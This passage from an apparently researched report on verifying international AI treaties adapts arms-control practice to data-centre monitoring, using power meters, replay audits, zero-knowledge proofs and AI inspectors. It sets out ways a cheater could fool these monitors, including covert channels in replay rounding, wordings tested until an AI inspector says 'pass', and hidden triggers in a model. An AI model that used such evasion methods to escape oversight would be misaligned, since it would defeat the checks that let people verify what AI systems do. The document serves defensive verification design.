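The researchers draw on arms control mainly for general methods. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency's work, not from portal monitoring at Votkinsk. They cite Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification for the long-standing practice of having the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times. CargoScan is a more specific precedent because the two sides chose one measurement and then excluded most of what the machine could have recorded.

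The table applies that approach to the three AI questions. The choices in the middle column are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Question | Least revealing sensor that might answer it | Excess information |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site hold only declared chips? | Random checks of serial numbers, with seals and cameras | The site's computing power, growth and layout |
| Did a training run exceed the agreed computation? | A chip count at small sites; power meters and replay of random steps at larger ones | With a count, the site's computing power; with replay, weights, training data and methods |
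| Are serving chips secretly training? | A slow power meter for the whole building if the hidden run would be large; a probe on each chip if it could be small | With a building meter, when the site is busy and the timing of large permitted runs; with probes, possibly the model's architecture |

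## Keeping an AI monitor within its limits

A monitor can collect too much, or pass on too much of what it collects. CargoScan's limits dealt mainly with collection, because the Soviet side could keep the middle of the missile out of the image. The owner of a data centre can also limit collection by allowing only a slow power meter. But inspectors usually need the model itself to check what a computation was for, so the owner has to give a machine access to its secrets and control what the machine outputs.

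### Slow sensors and single answers

A cap on a sensor's output protects a model's weights well. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter takes about 8 trillion bits. A building meter that takes two readings a second, at 16 bits each, produces about a billion bits a year. Even if every bit carried part of the model, copying the model would take almost 8,000 years. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second, like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used, could produce 8 trillion bits in 14 hours, although its readings would contain far less information than that about the weights.

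The cap does little to protect small secrets. A few hundred bits can describe the number and sizes of a model's layers, and a slow meter produces that many in less than a minute.

A sensor that takes fewer readings can still pick up fast signals. If a current rises and falls faster than the sensor samples it, the readings can show a false slow pattern that depends on the fast one. Kimpson took about 200,000 readings a second with no filter to prevent this. He calculated that when the chip was idle, unwanted fast signals could have added up to 13 times as much variation as the signals he meant to record. A filter made of simple electrical parts would block fast signals before the sensor recorded anything, and the owner could check it with ordinary instruments. The filter would cost very little, but it might also remove signals that inspectors need to find a small hidden run.

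A sealed processor can reduce the output further, for example to 365 bits a year if it reports once a day whether it has detected training. The hardware is cheap, but both sides have to trust the processor, as they do with an information barrier for warheads.

The parties also have to fix the threshold in advance. Otherwise, inspectors could ask each day whether a site had used more than a share of its capacity that they chose. They could start at half, then try a quarter or three quarters depending on the answer, and after twenty answers they would know the share used to about one part in a million. A fixed threshold prevents this, but the owner then knows how much it can hide, as with thresholds for warheads.

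### Fingerprints and random replay

Inspectors can check work in more detail if the owner commits to its data early and both sides later choose at random what to examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes network taps that could produce the commitments.

1. Taps on the cables between the data centre and the outside world calculate a short fingerprint of all passing data. Only the fingerprints go to the inspectors, and the owner stores the data.
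2. At the end of the month, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own. They combine the two numbers to choose segments of work, so neither side controls the choice.
3. The owner loads the data for those segments, with the model and code, into a computer in a room that neither side can enter alone.
4. The computer checks the data against the fingerprints, repeats the work and compares the results.
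5. The inspectors see "pass" or "fail" for each segment.

The storage is affordable. The same paper estimates that the owner of a site with 100,000 chips serving users at full speed would have to keep at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the site's cost.

Repeating the work exactly is harder. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips vary the order to save time. Owners can prevent this by fixing the order. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that with a fixed order, all 2,100 fine-tuning steps tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, came out identical to the last bit when repeated. Fixing the order made each step about 9 to 13 percent slower.

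Other measurements are less favourable. According to *DASH* (2026), fixing the order can slow attention, one of the main operations in training, by up to 37.9 percent, though better scheduling recovers part of the loss. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34 percent for one system that serves users. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model whose whole training run anyone can repeat step by step, even on chips from different makers, but its core operations ran several times slower than usual.

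If the two sides accept small differences instead, a cheat can hide information in them. *Fingerprinting* estimates that a cheat could still hide about 0.1 bits in each token, or word fragment, of a model's answers. At a site with 200,000 busy chips, this could total 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

Both sides also need to trust the replay computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a jointly trusted data centre for this purpose is one to six years away, and says rivals probably could not gain enough confidence in existing chips. It suggests the two sides could start with simpler precautions, such as on-site staff who have little contact with the outside world.

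### A month of random checks

Suppose a site divides each month's work into 10,000 segments and commits to the data for all of them, but in 200 segments, or 2 percent, the chips did something other than the declared work. Each segment the inspectors choose to replay has a 98 percent chance of matching the declaration. The chance that 50 segments all match is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so inspectors who replay 50 segments have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that doesn't match. If they replay 150, the chance is 95 percent.

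| False segments among 10,000 | 50 replays | 150 replays | 500 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 64% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 22% | 53% | 92% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 5% | 14% | 40% |

The chance of catching a cheat depends more on the share of segments that are false than on the size of the site. A cheat who falsified 0.5 percent of segments would have about an even chance of escaping detection in a month with 150 replays, but only a 5 percent chance of escaping for four such months in a row. These figures assume that replaying a false segment always exposes it. If replays exposed false segments only 80 percent of the time, 150 replays would have a 91 percent chance of catching a cheat who falsified 2 percent of segments.

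The replay computer would need about 1.5 percent of the site's capacity to repeat 150 segments in a month. The inspectors would receive 150 pass-or-fail bits each month, while the model's weights contain about 8 trillion bits. Leaking the weights through these results would take more than 4 billion years.

But 150 bits could hold an encryption key, which is often 128 bits long. If the inspecting party had secretly altered the replay computer, the computer could encode a key as a series of passes and failures. The owner would notice, because about half the results would be failures. A more careful spy might have the computer report one false failure a month and use its position among the 150 results as the message. Each message would carry about 7 bits, so sending a key would take about a year and a half. If the computer reported only whether all 150 segments had passed, it could leak at most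 one bit a month.

Replay covers only the committed segments, so inspectors would still need power meters to look for other work. Baker and colleagues also suggest using network taps to confirm that most of a site's memory holds agreed data, such as random numbers. This would leave little room for a hidden model, and the inspectors would learn only how much memory the site had.

### Processors that shield data in use

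Some processors can run a program while hiding its data from whoever operates the machine. They also sign a statement identifying the program, using a key that the manufacturer built in. Inspectors could use the signed statement to confirm that a replay computer was running the approved software.

Protection now barely slows some work. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that it reduced the speed of serving users by about 1 to 3 percent on Nvidia's B200 chips. The reduction was 30 to 40 percent with standard settings, which they considered avoidable. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that protection made delays about 21 to 30 percent longer on a single older H100.

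The main weakness is political, because both sides have to trust the manufacturers. The systems in these tests came from Intel and Nvidia, two American companies. A Chinese owner would have good reason to worry about hidden functions, and so would American inspectors if the chips were Chinese. *Fingerprinting* avoids relying on any one processor by giving both sides a copy of what passes between the parts, but that works better for a simple tap than for a computer running an entire model.

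### Proofs about computation

In principle, zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for a trusted computer. The owner commits to a model's weights, does the declared work on its own chips and produces a short proof that the result is correct. Inspectors can check the proof without seeing the weights or the data.

Much of the method consists of checking very large sums with little computation. Most of a model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. Inspectors check the sum in rounds. In each round, they send a random number, the owner replies with a short formula, and the remaining problem halves in size. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and an owner who started with a wrong total would almost certainly fail one of them.

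The owner's side of the work takes a great deal of computing power because it has to account for every intermediate value in the computation, using exact whole-number arithmetic that AI chips were not designed for. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares recent systems and measures several of them. The table combines its figures with results from *ZKTorch* (2025) and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The tests used different hardware and security settings, so the times give only a rough idea of progress.

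| System | What it proved | Time to make the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch, 2025 | One run of GPT-2, a small language model | 599 seconds | *ZKTorch* |
| zkPyTorch, 2025 | One token from an 8-billion-parameter model | 150 seconds | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Answers from models of 124 and 270 million parameters | 174 and 86 tokens a minute | Xia and colleagues |
| VeriLoRA, 2026 | One fine-tuning step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
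| Attestable, 2026 | Answers from a 31-billion-parameter model | 53 tokens a second | Xia and colleagues |

Attestable's figure is far better than the others. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that by mid-August Attestable had not said which proof system it used. A rival state would need to know, because a flaw in the system could let an owner prove a false claim.

Training is still harder to prove. VeriLoRA's developers reported that proving a step took about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If that ratio held for the 150 segments in the example above, proving them would take 15 times as much computation as the whole site used that month. Xia and colleagues measured higher ratios for VeriLoRA, from 5,000 to 11,000. They suggest committing to the work as it happens and proving only random samples, but at these ratios proving even a 1.5 percent sample would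 take too much computation.

Rules about a finished model could take less computation to check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed score on material that an auditor chooses. The computation needed does not grow with the length of training, and Xia and colleagues give a time of 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Such a proof might show that a model had passed an agreed safety test, but it would not show how much computation went into training it.

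A valid proof can also be misleading about how much computation the chips did. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which the owner chooses weights that make a large model equivalent to a much smaller one, so the chips have far less to do than the model's size suggests. Under a treaty, an owner could declare the large model, prove that it ran, and use the time saved for secret training.

Koopmanschap and Barten found cryptographic proofs of training in four of the eight proposals they compared. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that proofs about a model's answers still need research and development, and that none of the four vendors it examined sold such proofs.

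### An AI inspector that keeps nothing

Some rules require judgment to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers requiring developers to submit their training code so that inspectors can check it for restricted new methods, and suggests automating the review to protect secrets. A numerical threshold can't identify these methods, and a mathematical proof would need an exact definition of each one.

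*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as a go-between. The two sides agree on the model, its instructions, the material it can receive and the answers it can give. The model processes the private material, gives one of the permitted answers and keeps nothing. In the paper's simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The model receives both figures and can answer only "first" or "second".

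One proposal is to run the AI monitor on a special chip. The two sides would X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprints and enclose it in metal to block radio signals. Its memory would lose its contents when the power was turned off. Nvidia's existing H100 and H200 chips have no built-in way to guarantee that no data remains after a task, so the operator would have to isolate the machine and cut its power.

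In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a prototype from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked questions designed to extract private details from a document. Without defences, 57 to 100 percent of the answers repeated a detail word for word, depending on the model. Extra training reduced this to between 11 and 18 percent, and adding a second model to check and reword the answers reduced it to about 1 percent. Indirect questions still extracted details from one model 5 percent of the time. The check raised the time per answer from 2 or 3 seconds to about 11, or 40 if the answer needed rewording.

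These leaks came through free text. An AI inspector that could answer only "pass", "fail" or "unclear" would reveal less than two bits per question. The two sides would still have to agree on the questions, because a long series of narrow ones could together reveal a secret.

A wrong verdict is harder to prevent. The owner will want to examine the model before giving it secret code, but an owner with a copy can privately test different wordings until one makes the model output "pass" for forbidden code. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make such attacks easier. The side that trained the model could also have hidden a trigger in it. Using one model from each side might help, since an owner would then have to fool both.

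Both sides could still check a disputed "fail" after the AI monitor has been erased. If the model keeps no data between runs and does its calculations in a fixed order, a fresh copy will give the same verdict on the same material. The owner could reload the committed code, and both sides could watch the result repeat.

### The Votkinsk rules in a data centre

Defining a sensor's zone in writing would also work well for an AI monitor, though the definition would need more detail. The 1989 agreement set the edges of CargoScan's image but not how much data its computers could store. An agreement on a power meter would have to specify how many readings the meter takes per second, how precise they are, which chips they cover, and how long anyone may keep them.

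Some monitors can use a physical mask. A filter in front of a power meter works like the shield that could keep X-rays away from the middle of the missile. A replay computer or an AI inspector can't be masked this way because it has to process the secrets to do its job. The owner can only restrict what comes out, for example with a one-way cable or a display that shows a single word. If that restriction fails, everything inside could leak. At Votkinsk, even a complete leak from CargoScan's computer would have revealed only two strips of the missile.

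**The host's own measurements** could work better than they did in 1990. Soviet radiation detectors could show where the beam had gone, but not what CargoScan had recorded. *Fingerprinting* proposes a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a cable and gives the owner a copy of every bit sent to the inspectors. The owner knows the original data, so it can calculate each fingerprint itself and confirm that the inspectors received nothing else. It also controls when the fingerprints are sent, so their timing can't carry a message.

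**Erasure** is a weaker safeguard for an AI monitor than for an X-ray scanner, because a hidden second copy, already a concern at Votkinsk, could be a complete AI model. It would be safer to build the replay computer without permanent storage, turn it off after each session and never let any of its parts leave the room without the owner's consent.

**The repair rule** needs to differ from the four-hour rule at Votkinsk, under which the Americans lost their chance to X-ray a missile once its railcar left. If a replay computer breaks down, the site can keep working and storing its data, and inspectors can replay the chosen segments later. But readings missed while a power meter is broken can't be recovered. Limiting the length of each outage would not be enough, because six four-hour outages in a month would leave a site unwatched for a full day. The agreement should also limit total outage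 time each month and require a spare meter.

**Fallback inspections** for AI could follow the format used at Votkinsk. Inspectors would have a fixed number each year and choose when to use them, as they did with the eight canister openings. But reading a developer's code and data would reveal much more than looking into the front of a canister. A second replay on different hardware, a count of the chips, or the memory check that Baker and colleagues suggest would be less intrusive.

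Votkinsk largely lacked **an agreed test of readiness**, but the two sides could write one for an AI monitor. The inspectors would secretly choose times for the owner to run known training and see whether the monitor detected it. If it detected all 59 of 59 runs, the inspectors could be 95 percent confident that it would catch at least 95 percent of similar runs. The owner also needs a test, and could vary the chips' power use faster than the agreed limit to confirm that the stored readings did not change.

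### Changing software, perfect copies and later analysis

CargoScan is an imperfect model for an AI monitor. Its view depended largely on the height of its detectors and the timing of its beam, both of which Soviet officials could watch, whereas a software update could change what an AI monitor does without any visible sign. The two sides could store the program in memory that nobody can rewrite, or check before each use that its digital fingerprint matches the approved version's. But a program that nobody can change keeps its security flaws, so updates would have to be possible, and each would need a new approval.

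The owner's software also changes. One reference measurement was enough for the SS-25 because its second stage stayed the same length. Kimpson found that a monitor using a reference recorded over about four minutes on one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. Recording over several days largely solved this for one small model. A company that often changes its models would have to keep adding reference recordings, and each new recording would give it another chance to corrupt the reference.

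Digital copying makes a single failure more damaging. A full X-ray of an SS-25 would have helped American analysts understand the missile, but the United States would still have had to build one to have a working copy. Someone who copies an AI model's weights has the working product, and the original shows no sign of the theft. This is a strong reason to limit the total amount of data that can leave a monitor, whatever the data are supposed to contain.

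Stored data may also reveal more as analysis methods improve. CargoScan's two strips left out the SS-25's fuel channel, so no later analysis could recover it from them. But no one can rule out that future methods will extract more from years of an AI chip's power readings.

Even a fingerprint can reveal the data behind it. Inspectors can't reverse it, but they can guess the data, calculate the fingerprint of each guess and look for a match. If each fingerprint covered a single token, there would be only about 200,000 possibilities to try. *Fingerprinting* estimates that one fast specialised chip could work through every likely sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month. Faster chips will be able to work through longer sequences, so each fingerprint should cover far more than seven tokens.

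The owner could also keep the power readings and give the inspectors only digital fingerprints of them. In a dispute, the owner would hand over the readings for the hour in question, and the inspectors would use the fingerprints to check whether the owner had altered them. The inspectors would have evidence without holding an archive they could analyse years later.

### How failures would show

Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which a monitor raises alarms during honest work, from silent ones, in which it misses hidden training. A monitor can also leak information.

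| Failure | Likely sign |
|---|---|
| The reference omits a type of declared work | Almost constant alarms whenever the site does that work |
| The alarm level is too high, or the reference includes training | None, until inspectors run a known test |
| Honest work gives a slightly different result when replayed | Occasional failures that disappear on a second replay |
| The owner loses or withholds stored data | Nothing to load for a chosen segment |
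| The monitor sends too much over its approved cable | A mismatch in the owner's copy of the traffic |
| Someone hides a transmitter or keeps a memory chip | Perhaps none, unless a physical search finds it |

Testing a monitor on recordings of undisguised training would expose some silent failures. One of Kimpson's faulty monitors flagged only 0.17 percent of these recordings, while the working one flagged all of them. But the monitor he had corrupted with 90 seconds of training still flagged more than 99 percent, so it would have passed. The tests therefore also have to include training that closely resembles the permitted work.

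An alarm doesn't prove a violation either. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm almost the whole time the chip did harmless work he had not declared. He compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation before any accusation.

Replay needs the same caution. If technical faults caused one honest segment in 1,000 to fail, 150 replays a month would carry a 14 percent chance of at least one false failure in a given month and a more than 80 percent chance over a year. The two sides should repeat a failed segment, preferably on a second machine, before drawing conclusions.

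The rule for missing data needs to be stricter. In the example with 200 false segments, a random check of 150 segments would include about three false ones on average. If the agreement excused up to three lost segments a month, a cheating owner could claim that its disks had failed and escape detection in about 65 percent of months. Storage is cheap enough for the owner to keep several copies, so the agreement could treat every missing segment as a failed check.

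### When the two sides disagree about readiness

Suppose the inspecting party has installed a replay computer and considers it ready, but the owner's engineers find a component missing from the drawings and refuse to load any data. The engineers may have found a real risk, or they may be buying time for a secret training run. The inspectors at Votkinsk faced much the same uncertainty in March 1990.

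START's later rule, which kept disputed equipment out of use until the two sides agreed, would protect the owner's secrets but reward delay. Commitments work better because the taps keep producing fingerprints and the owner keeps storing its data while the argument continues. Once the computer is ready, the inspectors can choose segments from the whole period. The Americans could not go back and check the two missiles that apparently left Votkinsk in closed canisters.

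This works only if the taps are in use. If the dispute is about the taps, there is no reliable record to replay, and the agreement needs another restriction until the dispute is settled. The owner might have to turn off some of the chips under seal, or accept more visits. The restriction should be burdensome enough to discourage invented objections, but light enough that an owner with a real objection can still raise it.

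The two governments would need to settle these terms before installation:

- the tests that the monitor has to pass, including the owner's test for excess collection, and who signs the result
- the drawings, software and storage details that the inspecting party hands over, and how long the owner has to study them
- a deadline for written objections, each of which has to name a specific risk and a change that would remove it
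- the work that the site can do while an objection is open, and the records it has to keep
- the software and hardware changes that require a new test
- who decides what caused a fault, and what happens if the two sides can't agree
- the number of failed or missing segments that leads to a fallback inspection

The deadline protects the inspectors from endless questions, and handing over the drawings early gives the owner a fair chance to raise its concerns in time. Engineers from both sides should also meet at the monitor as soon as an objection arrives. In 1990 such a meeting settled the dispute in five days, but three missiles had already left.
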